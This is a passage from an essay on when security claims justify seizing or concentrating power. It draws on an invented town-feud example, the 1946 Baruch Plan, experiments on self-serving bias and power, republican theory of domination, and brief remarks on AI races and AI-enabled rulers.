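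### Who answers for the reaction

Jervis calls the security dilemma a "no fault" explanation, because everyone and no one is to blame. That excuses actors too easily, because under Weber's ethic of responsibility an actor must answer for any reaction it could have foreseen.

The barn's net gain of 1 depended on the Harts' neighbours handing over their guns and doing nothing else. But families who fear the Harts may hide their best rifles or plan to storm the barn. If such reactions raise the chance of a massacre with the barn from 4 per cent to 7, the barn prevents 3 units of harm but still does 5, for a net loss of 2. Even a rise of one percentage point would reduce the gain to zero. The armoury with three locks should frighten people less. Even if reactions raised the chance of a massacre with the armoury from 6 per cent to 7, it would still have a net gain of 2.1.

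The Harts may reply that a neighbour who storms the barn does so freely and must answer for it himself, but they may have to answer for it too. In 1948 an English court considered the case of a decorator who went out to buy wallpaper and left his client's front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole some jewellery. The thief acted freely, but the court held the decorator liable because the point of locking the door was to prevent theft. Two people can both be responsible for the same loss, and the decorator's carelessness did not make the thief any less guilty.

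The reply also damages the Harts' own argument, because the feud they want to stop consists of other people's free choices. If they take credit for preventing that violence, they must also accept responsibility for any violence they provoke.

Still, if every reaction counted equally against the actor who provoked it, a bully could forbid anything by threatening to respond badly. Suppose a shopkeeper refuses to pay protection money, and the gang burns down the street. He should perhaps have warned his neighbours, but few people would blame him for the fire. He had a right to keep his money, and the gang was not afraid of him. The Harts' neighbours, however, have reason to be afraid. The more reasonable a rival's fear is, the less responsibility an actor can shift to the rival.

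What the actor knew also matters. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera points out that in some spirals a state knowingly takes measures that threaten others. Such a state cannot plead ignorance and has to argue that it had no safer choice.

### Is dominance the only safety?

The American political scientist John Mearsheimer argues that great powers are usually in just that position. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he starts from the usual realist assumption that states are trying to survive with no authority above them. Great powers can hurt one another, and none can be certain of the others' intentions. Since no state knows how strong its rivals will be in twenty years, he argues, it can feel secure only with a lead so large that nobody can challenge it. He thinks oceans make it practically impossible for a state to dominate the world unless it gains clear nuclear superiority.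 A great power should therefore try to dominate its own region and stop other powers from dominating theirs. Scholars call this view offensive realism.

If Mearsheimer is right, great powers are as hard to tell apart as Hobbes's two conquerors, for as long as anyone can resist them.

Defensive realists accept most of his assumptions but reject the conclusion. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states mainly want to keep their position, because too much strength leads others to unite against them. Stephen Walt found in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states usually ally against the most threatening power (balancing) and less often join it (bandwagoning). The MIT handout lists a mistaken belief in bandwagoning as one cause of spirals, because a state that expects others to give in will threaten them too readily.

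The history mostly favours the defensive realists. Napoleon, Wilhelm II, Hitler and the rulers of imperial Japan all sought to dominate their regions, and coalitions defeated all of them. Mearsheimer answers that balancing is slow and unreliable, because each state hopes another will do it. He also cites a count of 63 wars between 1815 and 1980, in which the side that started the war won 39 times. But a state can win a war without becoming safe. Bismarck won his wars, but Jervis notes that the mistrust they left made it harder for him to keep the peace.

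The United States is Mearsheimer's only modern example of a state that achieved dominance, and it had wide oceans on two sides and no great power next door. Its case suggests that dominance may be quite safe for a state that already has it. For most states, the attempt is the dangerous part, because rivals can see what is coming and still have time to stop it. An actor that claims only dominance will make it safe therefore has to show that it is likely to succeed.

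### The American atomic monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and in the middle of 1946 it had about nine. That June it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's delegate, presented the plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. In his speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, he proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity in every country, starting with uranium mining, and that alone could do research on atomic explosives.

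The dispute was mostly about the order of the steps. Under Baruch's plan, countries would first agree on the system of control, get it working and set punishments for violators that no great power could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after that. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman would not give up American weapons without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own.

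Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. According to an American government summary published by ICAAD, his plan would ban making or using atomic weapons, require all stocks to be destroyed within three months of ratification, and subject any control system to a Security Council veto. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported that summer that Gromyko thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. In February 1947, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947), he told the Council that the American plan was one-sided and came from a wish to secure a monopoly. He called this wish an illusion, since no country could keep such a monopoly indefinitely.

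Each plan would have put the larger risk on the other side. If the Soviet Union had accepted Baruch's, foreigners would have inspected its mines and factories while the Americans still had bombs, and it would have had to trust them to scrap those bombs later. Even then, the United States would have known how to make more. If the Americans had accepted Gromyko's, they would have destroyed their bombs with little way to find out whether the Soviets were secretly building some. They also feared the Soviet army in Europe. OSTI's *International control*, a US Department of Energy history, points out that American troops were going home at the time.

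Jervis suggests breaking a large bargain into small exchanges, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. Baruch's plan had stages, but the concession the Soviets wanted most came last. The United States could have offered to stop making bombs on the day the first inspectors arrived in the Soviet Union, and to keep its few existing ones until the system worked. It would have risked little, because it could have resumed production if the Soviets turned the inspectors away.

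It may not have helped, because Stalin had put his own bomb project under a special committee two weeks after Hiroshima, long before Baruch spoke. The Soviet papers in Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The commission approved the principles of the American plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, with the Soviet Union abstaining, and both countries continued their bomb programs. A state seeking dominance would not have needed to offer as much as Baruch did, unless it was counting on a refusal, but a frightened Soviet leader could still reasonably have refused.

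Some people wanted to use the American atomic monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote soon after the war that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the atomic plants of any country that was not a firm ally. In a lecture at the end of 1947, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed a powerful alliance that would invite the Soviet Union to join on the alliance's terms and threaten war if it refused. He was inclined to think the Soviets would give in. But in a private letter the following May, he wrote that they probably would not yield without war, that they might overrun Western Europe and ruin it beyond repair, and that the war would still be worthwhile.

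Russell hated war, and his reasoning was consequentialist. He thought a war fought after both sides had many bombs would be far worse, and that without a world government it was bound to come. But he was too sure it would come. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and it never fought a nuclear war with the United States, though this was partly luck. The threat he proposed might not have worked either. In May 1949 an American military committee concluded that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not by themselves force a surrender. A failed threat would also have convinced Stalin that he needed the bomb even more urgently.

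Russell later denied ever supporting such a policy. In 1959 he admitted that he had, and said he had forgotten. He explained that he had hoped the threat would be enough, but that nobody can make a threat without being prepared to have his bluff called.

### When a contest is a race

People who want to move first often say that they are in a race. In 1903 a British army memorandum recommended building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its reasoning, which Jervis quotes, was that if only Britain or only Russia built a railway, that country would gain an advantage, and if both did, they would spend a good deal of money and be no better off. The memorandum did not mention the possibility that neither country would build one.

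Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that the fact that many companies and countries are hurrying to build advanced AI does not show that hurrying is good for them. She imagines champions who play chess with great determination at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, because they have misunderstood what they can win. She also compares AI developers to cities that each haul a wooden horse through the gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers.

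This invented example shows what would make this a real race. Suppose all the horses hold the same thing, either treasure or soldiers. A city gains 10 if it alone has treasure, loses 10 if only its rival has it, and neither gains nor loses if both do. Any city attacked by soldiers loses 100. The table gives one city's average result.

| | Neither hauls | Only this city hauls | Both haul | Only the rival hauls |
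|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of soldiers, who attack only cities that let them in | 0 | 4.5 | −5 | −9.5 |
| 20% chance of soldiers, who attack only cities that let them in | 0 | −12 | −20 | −8 |
| 20% chance of soldiers, who attack both cities | 0 | −12 | −20 | −28 |

In the top row, the city does better by hauling its horse in, whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if neither hauled. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is a real race. In the middle row, the city should leave its horse outside even if its rival is already pulling one in. In the bottom row, the city does better by hauling only if its rival hauls too. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who will catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them may run after a rabbit because he doubts the others. Cities in that position have strong reason to find out whether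 their rivals would agree to stop.

An onlooker who saw two cities hauling could not tell what incentives they faced. Yet Grace observes that people use the word "race" to excuse great harm to others, and to justify giving up on coordination because they assume that nothing will stop their rivals. Whether either argument holds depends on the incentives, so anyone who makes it has to show what each side would gain or lose by stopping.

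Sometimes only one side is racing to build a weapon. Many scientists joined the American bomb project because they were afraid that Germany would build a bomb first. Late in 1944, an intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were nowhere near building one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the project when he learned that the Germans had given up. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, and some now said that the bomb would shorten the war with Japan.

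## Self-deception and the evidence of motive

Rotblat later recalled that when he asked his colleagues why they were staying, most cited scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Those who spoke of shortening the war with Japan may have meant it and had a good argument. But when someone's stated reason disappears and his choice stays the same, it is fair to wonder whether that reason ever drove the choice. He need not be lying, because people can come to believe a claim that suits them.

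### How a convenient claim becomes a belief

The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that they think would persuade a neutral observer. Such a case is easy to build for a security claim, because most powerful actors have some real enemies and nobody can prove that a danger will not grow.

Suppose the eldest Hart would like to run the town but thinks of himself as a decent man. He asks the people who were shot at how bad the feud is, but doesn't ask whether the clans have made peace. What he hears may be true, but it is incomplete. He also demands more proof of peace than of danger. When a farmhand reports a new threat, he asks himself whether he can believe it, but when the priest reports a reconciliation, he asks whether he must, a contrast drawn by the psychologist Thomas Gilovich. Then he describes ruling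 his neighbours as protecting them, which lets him take pride in something he would otherwise be ashamed of.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a 1979 experiment in which David Messick and Keith Sentis told students that one person had worked seven hours for $25, and asked what someone who had worked ten hours should get. Students who imagined that they had worked the ten hours said $35.24 on average, which is close to the same hourly rate. Those who imagined that they had worked the seven hours said $30.29. Paying by the hour and keeping people's pay similar are both defensible principles, but the students leaned towards whichever one favoured them.

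### Experiments on bargaining and persuasion

Babcock and Loewenstein studied this bias for several years using an imaginary lawsuit. One student plays a plaintiff who wants $100,000 for a motorcycle accident, and another plays the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence, guess how much a real judge awarded after reading them, and earn a reward if their guess is accurate. They then have half an hour to settle, and legal fees mount while they argue. In the early experiments, plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as defendants'.

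In a 1995 version of the experiment, some pairs of students learned which side they were on only after reading the evidence. About 6 per cent of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 28 per cent of the pairs who knew from the start. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. They also found self-serving judgements of fairness in pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

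Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment. Students who knew their side in advance again settled less often, and their tendency to weigh the legal arguments in their own favour accounted for the whole difference. But the effect was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success. The direction of the original result seems more trustworthy than its size.

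The most useful experiment in the series tried to remove the bias. Babcock and colleagues had 49 pairs of business students negotiate the same case, and asked about half of the pairs to list the weaknesses of their own side first. Only 4 per cent of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35 per cent of the others. The sample was small (4 per cent was a single pair), but the students' guesses about the judge's decision also moved much closer together. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had not helped. They expected their opponents to have it but thought they were immune. So a ruler who says he knows that power distorts judgement gives us little reassurance, and it would be better to ask him to list the weaknesses of his own case.

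Experience does not seem to remove the bias either. Stark and Milyavsky studied 468 American law students playing counsel in a similar case, and they point out that earlier research found overconfidence and self-serving judgements of fairness in practising lawyers too. Lawyers argue for someone else, as officials do, and Niebuhr thought people deceive themselves even more readily on behalf of a group.

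An experiment by Rafael Di Tella and colleagues (2015) comes closest to the psychology of a false security claim. It let some players take more of a partner's tokens than others could. Those players took more, and were also more likely to say that their partners were corrupt. The Harts would be doing something similar if they noticed how easily they could disarm their neighbours and then decided that those neighbours were violent. However, Verrina ran a similar experiment with more people in *Upset but (almost) correct* (2025) and did not find the effect. If anything, beliefs were biased the other way. Critics of the powerful will find the original result attractive, but they should hold it to the same standard as any other.

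The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people might deceive themselves because a person who believes his own story tells it more convincingly. Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested this idea in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019). They gave 288 people an intelligence test and told half of them that they could earn €15 by convincing interviewers that they had done well. Before the interviews, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group of four, and was paid in a way that rewarded honest estimates. Accurate estimates would have averaged 50 per cent. The actual average was 57.8 per cent in the control group and 62 per cent among people who expected to have to persuade someone.

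That difference would not have been statistically significant without one unusually modest person in the control group, but a second experiment with 400 people found a larger gap, of 54.4 per cent against 60.8. When partly random feedback made people more confident, each extra percentage point of confidence raised the interviewers' estimates of them by about a third of a point. This effect did not appear among interviewers who had taken a short lesson in spotting lies. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) likewise found that people overrate themselves when they expect to have to persuade others, and that they look for information in ways that bring them more good news.

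A gap of four to six points will not turn a modest man into a tyrant, but it matters when the decision is close. The Harts had assumed a 5 per cent chance that they would become tyrants, and the case for their barn failed if the chance was above 6.25 per cent. Anyone who makes a security argument in public has to persuade people, so the experiments give us some reason to expect him to overrate his own fitness while he does it.

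### Taking more as power grows

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues studied how people use power. They randomly assigned 162 students at a Swiss business school to be leaders and let each divide real money between himself and his followers. A selfish choice gave the leader 50 points more than the default and cost his followers 60 in total. The predicted chance of a selfish choice was 39 per cent for leaders with one follower and three options, and 78 per cent for those with three followers and an additional, even more selfish option.

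In a second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues first asked everyone what a responsible leader would do, before anyone knew who would lead. Only about 3 per cent endorsed the selfish choice. They then appointed 168 leaders, who made fifteen decisions each, and gave some of them more power after the fifth and tenth. Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish choice, 47 per cent of those with little power never made it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19 per cent of those with more power. People who scored high on honesty took less at the start, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. The effect was stronger in people with high testosterone. In a later study of power and narcissism, Mead et al. (2018) point out that not everyone who gains power misuses it.

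These results may reflect larger temptations and more thinly spread harm more than the students' character. The extra option that came with more power gave the leader 150 points, three times as much as the ordinary selfish choice. With three followers, the ordinary choice also took only 20 points from each, while a single follower would have lost 60. Someone deciding whether to hand over his rifle may not care much about the distinction, since real power usually brings larger temptations too.

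The students in this experiment differed from rulers in important ways. Bendahan and colleagues chose leaders at random because corrupt people may seek power, which would make it hard to tell whether power had changed them. But rulers are not a random sample, and the experiment cannot show whether people who fight for power are greedier or more public-spirited than average. The students played for modest sums over a short time, without courts, newspapers or rivals. The leaders did not have to claim that their followers were dangerous, and the experiment measured only how much they took, not how they justified taking it.

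### Distrusting one's own case for power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, argued in 2008 that people who conclude they should take power for the common good have special reason to distrust that conclusion. In *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he suggests that some of our ancestors sincerely thought themselves better than the corrupt leaders they overthrew, then used power for their own benefit and left more descendants. If so, we may have inherited a tendency to feel righteous when we seek power and to exploit it once we have it, without ever planning to.

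Someone who feels sure that he should seize power would therefore feel much the same if he were wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that seizing power is best in one out of ten cases in which people consider it, and that it seems best to them in 90 per cent of the cases where it is best and 60 per cent of the others. Then people who think seizing power is best are right only about 14 per cent of the time (0.09 ÷ 0.63).

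Yudkowsky's remedy is a rule against cheating to seize power, even when doing so would benefit the tribe. He thinks it wiser not to write "even when it *seems* to benefit the tribe", because would-be rulers will reply that in their case it really would. He defends the rule on consequentialist grounds, much as Luban defended a ban on most preventive wars.

Yudkowsky's story about our ancestors is a guess, but his argument depends only on the weaker premise that people are biased in their own favour when they judge, and the experiments offer some support for that. He does not apply the rule to a well-designed AI, because he thinks it would have no inherited tendency to be corrupted by power. One reader objected that he had not shown whether this tendency comes from our species' particular history or from competition in general, which could also affect rival AIs.

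If only scrupulous people obey the rule against cheating to seize power, they leave power to everyone else. In July 1944 Claus von Stauffenberg and other German officers tried to kill Hitler and take over the state by misusing an emergency plan for putting down unrest. They broke the rule, and most people now think they were right to try. The rule does allow a conscientious person to stand for office, join an alliance or help to stop someone else's coup. But where nobody can lawfully remove a murderous government, it seems wrong to follow the rule regardless of the consequences. Someone in that position can still take Yudkowsky's warning seriously by asking sceptical allies to look for mistakes in his reasoning, and by arranging in advance who will take power from him afterwards.

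Yudkowsky assumes that power corrupts. In an online debate in 2026, one writer argued instead that completely secure power would make rulers better. Past rulers, he said, were cruel largely because rivals might overthrow and kill them. A ruler with an obedient superintelligent AI would have nobody to fear and, like the rulers Felix imagined, could easily be generous. Since most people feel more good will than ill will towards others, the writer argued, such a ruler would probably become kinder with time. He put the risk of a truly horrible ruler at 1 to 10 per cent, and said he was very unsure. He would have preferred not to build such an AI yet, but thought giving one to everybody would be more dangerous than giving it to a few people.

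His opponent answered that rulers have usually treated people worse when they had more power over them. King Leopold II was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time, so the difference cannot lie in his character. This is a good comparison, although Leopold also made a fortune from Congolese forced labour, which a ruler with advanced AI would not need. The opponent therefore added that the early United States did not need Native Americans' labour and still treated them terribly. He also expected rulers to want an AI that agreed with them, which would leave nobody to correct their mistakes.

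The leaders in Bendahan's experiments had fairly secure power, because their followers could not punish or even identify them, and the more powerful ones still took more. That counts somewhat against the optimist. But the leaders were students, who can always use more money, whereas his imaginary ruler has everything he could want. The optimist admits that nobody has ever held power of that kind, so his prediction rests on psychology alone, and anyone hoping to become such a ruler would very much like to believe it.

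### Is a sincere rationaliser to blame?

The Harts had an excuse when a forged letter fooled them, because it would have fooled anyone. It is less clear whether they have an excuse if they fooled themselves. Holly Smith discussed a similar problem in "Culpable Ignorance" (1983). In her example, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He meant well, but he would have known better if he had read his medical journals. He is clearly to blame for not reading them, but it is harder to explain why he should be more to blame than a colleague who didn't read them either and happened to have no such patient.

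Gideon Rosen drew a more radical conclusion in two articles in 2003 and 2004. He argues that a person who does wrong from ignorance is to blame only if he is to blame for the ignorance, which means he must have taken too little care earlier. If he did not realise then that he was taking too little care, he was ignorant at that point too, and we have to look further back. We can stop only at a moment when he did something he knew to be wrong. Since we can rarely be confident that there was such a moment, Rosen thinks we can rarely be confident that anyone is to blame.

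If Rosen is right, a thorough self-deceiver may have a better excuse than someone who hesitates, which is hard to accept. William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that we can blame people for ignorance they could reasonably have been expected to avoid, if it came from vices such as arrogance, laziness or contempt for other views, even if they never knew they were doing wrong. This is closer to how we ordinarily judge people in power. An overworked doctor may have had no time to read, but a ruler has staff to investigate for him. He usually also has critics who tell him to his face that he is mistaken, and his excuse gets weaker each time he sends one away.

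The bargaining experiments also suggest that little care would have been needed, since writing down the weaknesses of one's own case takes only a few minutes. A man who takes control of a whole town without doing so has been negligent, even if he believed everything he said. He is probably less to blame than a liar, but his neighbours can ask for their guns back without deciding how much less.

### Why words prove little

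Outsiders can seldom observe how someone came to believe a security claim, so they have to infer his motives from what he says and does. Bayes' rule tells them how much to change their minds. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that an actor who wants control is after dominance, and a 70 per cent chance that he is after security. Suppose too that 95 per cent of security-seekers and 90 per cent of dominance-seekers would say that they were acting for the sake of security. All these numbers are invented. Once he has said it, the chance that he is a dominance-seeker is

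(0.30 × 0.90) ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.27 ÷ 0.935,

or about 29 per cent. His speech has moved the estimate by one percentage point, because nearly everyone in his position would make it. A lie detector would not help much, since a self-deceiver would pass.

Suppose that someone asks him to accept an outside veto over his use of power, and that 60 per cent of security-seekers but only 10 per cent of dominance-seekers would agree. Each row of the table starts from 30 per cent.

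| What the actor does | Security-seekers who would do it | Dominance-seekers who would do it | Chance that he seeks dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites security | 95% | 90% | 29% |
| Refuses the veto | 40% | 90% | 49% |
| Accepts the veto | 60% | 10% | 7% |

An actor who refuses a veto is still slightly more likely to be a security-seeker than a dominance-seeker. An honest actor may fear that whoever holds the veto will be too slow in an emergency or will be working for the enemy. If we suppose that half of security-seekers and 90 per cent of dominance-seekers would also refuse to set a date for giving up control, then this second refusal raises the chance of dominance from 49 to 63 per cent. But this calculation treats the refusals as independent. If the same fear would lead an honest actor to refuse both, the second refusal is weaker evidence of dominance.

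People who start from different estimates will also disagree after seeing the same evidence. The refused veto raises a friendly neighbour's estimate of the chance of dominance from 10 per cent to 20, and a suspicious neighbour's from 60 to 77. Both can be reasoning correctly. To agree, they will need either much stronger evidence or a better reason for their starting estimates.

### Costly reassurance

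The example works only if dominance-seekers find the veto much harder to accept than security-seekers do. If the actor can ignore the veto, perhaps half of the dominance-seekers will accept it, and there is then a 26 per cent chance that an actor who accepts it is one of them. In "Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation" (2000), the American political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that a state can show that it is trustworthy by conceding so much that an untrustworthy state would hesitate to do the same.

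Suppose winning the town's trust is worth 5 to the Harts, whatever their motives. By giving another family a key to the barn, they lose 2 in delay and bother if they only want to stop the feud, but 8 if they want to rule, because they could no longer use the guns as they pleased. They will hand over the key only if they want to stop the feud, so the neighbours learn their motive. If the loss were the same for either motive, the neighbours would learn nothing, because the Harts would always hand over the key at a loss of 1 and never at a loss of 6. A useful gesture must also be safe enough for a frightened actor to survive if the other side takes advantage of it.

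Kydd applies this reasoning to the end of the Cold War. Earlier Soviet leaders had also spoken about peace, and many Western officials distrusted Mikhail Gorbachev when he did. But in 1987 he signed a treaty under which the Soviet Union destroyed many more missiles than the United States, and he then withdrew his army from Afghanistan. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A leader who planned to invade the West would have needed those tanks. In 1989 he let communist governments in Eastern Europe fall, and by then few people in the West still thought he was bluffing. By the same standard, Baruch's offer in 1946 was only weak evidence of American motives, because it put the major American concession last.

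Several kinds of conduct should cost a dominance-seeker more than a security-seeker:

- He gives someone outside his control the power to say no, and obeys when they use it.
- He pays people to look for evidence against his own case, and publishes what they find.
- He chooses the less controlling of two measures that would protect people about equally well.
- He leaves harmless people alone. In "Sheep in Sheep's Clothing" (1997), Kydd counts a state's treatment of weak neighbours and minorities as evidence of its motives, since fear is a poor explanation for bullying people who are no danger.
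- He gives up some control when the danger shrinks, without finding a new danger to replace it.

A patient dominance-seeker could do all these things while others could stop him, then change his behaviour once they no longer could. His conduct after that point would be the best evidence of his motives, but it would come too late to help anyone. So a concession that limits what he can do later, such as letting another family hold a key, is worth more than one that only shows him behaving well today.

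## Domination and the limits on emergency power

The town can learn something about the Harts' motives from a second key, which also makes the town less dependent on them. While the Harts have the only key, their neighbours are safe only as long as the Harts want them to be. Republican political philosophers, who take their name from the Roman Republic, think this dependence is wrong in itself, whoever holds the key.

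### The kindly master

The Romans called a slave's dependence on his master's will *dominatio*. Pettit (2026) explains in *Domination and Subordination* that they saw the slave as wholly unfree, however much latitude his master gave him. A free person could make a range of choices under the law's protection, whatever anyone else wanted him to do.

Pettit contrasts this idea with Isaiah Berlin's view that people are free as long as others don't interfere with their choices. Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of the doors when he likes. Anyone who walks through does so only because the doorkeeper allows it. Pettit calls this standby control, and thinks it takes away freedom even if the doorkeeper never shuts a door.

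Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, quotes Pettit's 1996 definition of domination, in which the stronger party can interfere at will and "with impunity." A kind master may never give his servant an unwelcome order, but the servant will still watch the master's moods. Hamilton mentions a spouse who showers a bad-tempered partner with praise to avoid an outburst. She does not speak freely, even though nobody has interfered with her. Pettit adds that a husband or employer with such power dominates even if he wishes he didn't have it.

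Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that freedom depends on how probable interference is, and a reliably kind master may make it very improbable. In the rule for comparing control with danger, they would care about *a*, the chance of abuse, while Pettit would still object if *a* were zero. The critics have a point, since almost anybody could harm us in theory and we do not feel enslaved by our neighbours. Pettit allows for this by treating domination as a matter of degree. A mugger has power over his victim for a few minutes, while a husband whose wife is legally subject to him may have power over her for a lifetime, and power is worse when its holder can use it easily and safely. Even if a kind master is unlikely to interfere, that depends on his mood, and his servant can keep the chance low only by pleasing him.

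### What the first four premises leave open

If the Harts prove their first four premises, which cover everything except their own fitness, they have shown that somebody should lock up the guns. But the feud gives no reason to also let the keeper ignore the town's complaints, or to leave the town with no way to dismiss him.

A consequentialist may say that domination is another harm to be counted in *C*, the certain cost of control, and that the benefits outweigh it if the proportionality premise is sound. This is a fair way to decide whether to have a keeper at all. But the townspeople also object to who does the weighing. If the Harts add up the harms to everyone and find them acceptable, they have still made the decision without their neighbours, who wanted a share in it.

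Pettit's objection therefore changes the fifth premise. Fitness has so far meant a character that makes abuse unlikely, but a republican would say that nobody's character is good enough, and that a fit keeper is one whom others can overrule and remove. In *Freedom as Antipower*, Pettit makes the political version of this point, objecting that Berlin's idea of freedom leaves room for a benign dictatorship.

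Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, gives a fuller account of what it takes to justify power. He is a philosopher who writes mainly about the automated systems that companies and governments use to decide what people may know or have. In his view, any power that some people have over others faces presumptive objections, however well they use it. Such power threatens the freedom of the people under it, puts them in unequal relations with those who hold it, and keeps them from shaping their common life.

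Lazar says the powerful must meet three standards to answer these objections. They must use power for justified ends (the "what" standard). They must follow proper procedures, such as treating like cases alike, explaining their decisions, and letting people contest them ("how"). And they must have the authority to decide, which for institutions that pervade people's lives should come from the people themselves ("who"). The first four premises of the security argument address only the "what" standard. Lazar accepts that a great enough good might override the objections, but he denies that it would fully answer them.

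Lazar's example comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Phone apps could help trace the contacts of infected people. They would probably have worked best together with human tracers, but this would have required a central database of who had met whom. The apps needed Bluetooth software from Google and Apple, and the two companies chose a design that protected privacy but could not support the human tracers. Lazar objects that the choice belonged to the health authorities of democracies, whether or not the companies chose well. One could defend the companies by replying that refusing to help build such a database also limits the power of governments, but this does not answer Lazar's question about who should decide.

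People's acceptance of the power would not be enough to justify it either, since a servant may sincerely believe that his master has the right to rule him. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) uses "legitimacy" to mean the belief among those subject to power that it is rightful, and observes that good performance does not guarantee this belief.

### Living with people who want different things

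People often begin to fear others when they think those others want a different world. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this fear in his essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* (artificial general intelligence). He starts from a well-known story about an AI that wants only to make paperclips and kills everybody because it can use their atoms. Some readers take the story to mean that any powerful agent with different values is an enemy, and that the only way to be safe is to get power first.

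Carlsmith imagines people who love paperclips. They obey the law, treat their neighbours kindly, and fill their garages with boxes of them. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors and people who listen to noise music. He then supposes that they work harder and organise better than everyone else, and by entirely fair means become more powerful than all other groups combined. Everyone else keeps secure rights and plenty of space, but most of the future's resources go into paperclips.

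Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but he denies that it would resemble an invasion. There are large moral differences between defending ourselves against people who try to kill us, competing with people who have other tastes, and attacking such people to get our own way. Only an attack like an attempt to kill us justifies violent defence. He argues that the more differences in values we treat as grounds for coercion, the more we are asking either for violence or for everyone to have the same values. He wants us to give other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake, which he calls being "nice". If he is right, the threat premise needs evidence that others are likely to attack or oppress people, not just that they would do something else with the world.

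Carlsmith separates the two worries by stipulating that we somehow know the paperclip-lovers will keep respecting everyone's rights. They would then resemble Pettit's kindly master, who has power over others but chooses not to abuse it. In real life nobody could know this, and everyone else would need some way to enforce their rights before the paperclip-lovers became too strong. The same would be true of a group that took power to stop the paperclip-lovers.

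Carlsmith doubts that restraint is enough. People could respect property, obey the law and vote on everything, and still end up in a world without love, joy or even consciousness. For good things to last, he concludes, someone who cares about them must have enough power to preserve them. In a lecture at Stanford in October 2024, he recalled Timothy Treadwell, an environmentalist who tried to live gently among grizzly bears until one of them ate him. Carlsmith also praised the eradication of smallpox, in which people were plainly right to take control of nature. He warned against dismissing a danger as unreal because believing in it could justify frightening behaviour. He does not say how much power is enough, but preserving something usually takes much less power than deciding everything.

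### When the alternative is a worse master

The Harts can use Pettit's own definition of domination to argue against him. If they leave the guns where they are, any gunman from the feuding clans can threaten a farmer with impunity, so the clans already dominate the farmer. Turning the Harts away would leave him dominated by the clans, who shoot people, rather than by the Harts, who don't.

Pettit accepts much of this. He thinks people need a state to protect them from one another, because poverty, illness and unequal bargaining power put some at the mercy of others. He also accepts that "any state with the ability to resource and protect citizens against domination" will probably be strong enough to dominate them. He answers that the people it protects must share equally in controlling how it uses its power.

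He describes several kinds of control. Some limit the government's power in advance, by dividing it among several bodies and entrenching rights. Others let people challenge what the government does, in the courts, the press and the streets, which requires independent sources of information. People must also be able to choose who governs, directly or through bodies they can watch. In the Harts' town, this might mean that the keeper cannot open the barn alone, that anyone may inspect his records and complain, and that the town elects him each spring.

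Even then, some people will dislike what the keeper does. Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test" for such cases. People who lose should be able to regard the decision as bad luck under a system they controlled as much as anyone else did, not as the work of a hostile will. The clans should be able to regard decisions against them this way too. Pettit thinks that even convicted prisoners can count as free persons if they still live under the same system of security as everyone else, so disarming a dangerous family doesn't take away its right to complain.

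This reply answers the Harts' argument when there is time to set up some control over them. If the massacre is coming tonight, a republican can let the Harts take the guns, since a few days under their power would be a lesser evil than the massacre. But the town can meet in the morning to start setting up that control. The reply is less help to outsiders such as the Melians, who have no vote in the state that claims to protect them. Pettit has argued elsewhere that peoples should not dominate one another, but no world assembly can yet make a great power comply.

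### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic had an office for this kind of emergency, the dictatorship. The Republic's two highest officials, the consuls, normally served for a year, and each could veto the other, which prevented tyranny but could also cause deadlock. When the Republic was in great danger, the Romans could appoint a dictator to take command. Van den Berge explains in *Roman Dictatorship* that no other official could veto the dictator's decisions, and that citizens could not appeal to the people against his punishments. Twenty-four attendants carried the dictator's symbols of authority, twice as many as a consul had.

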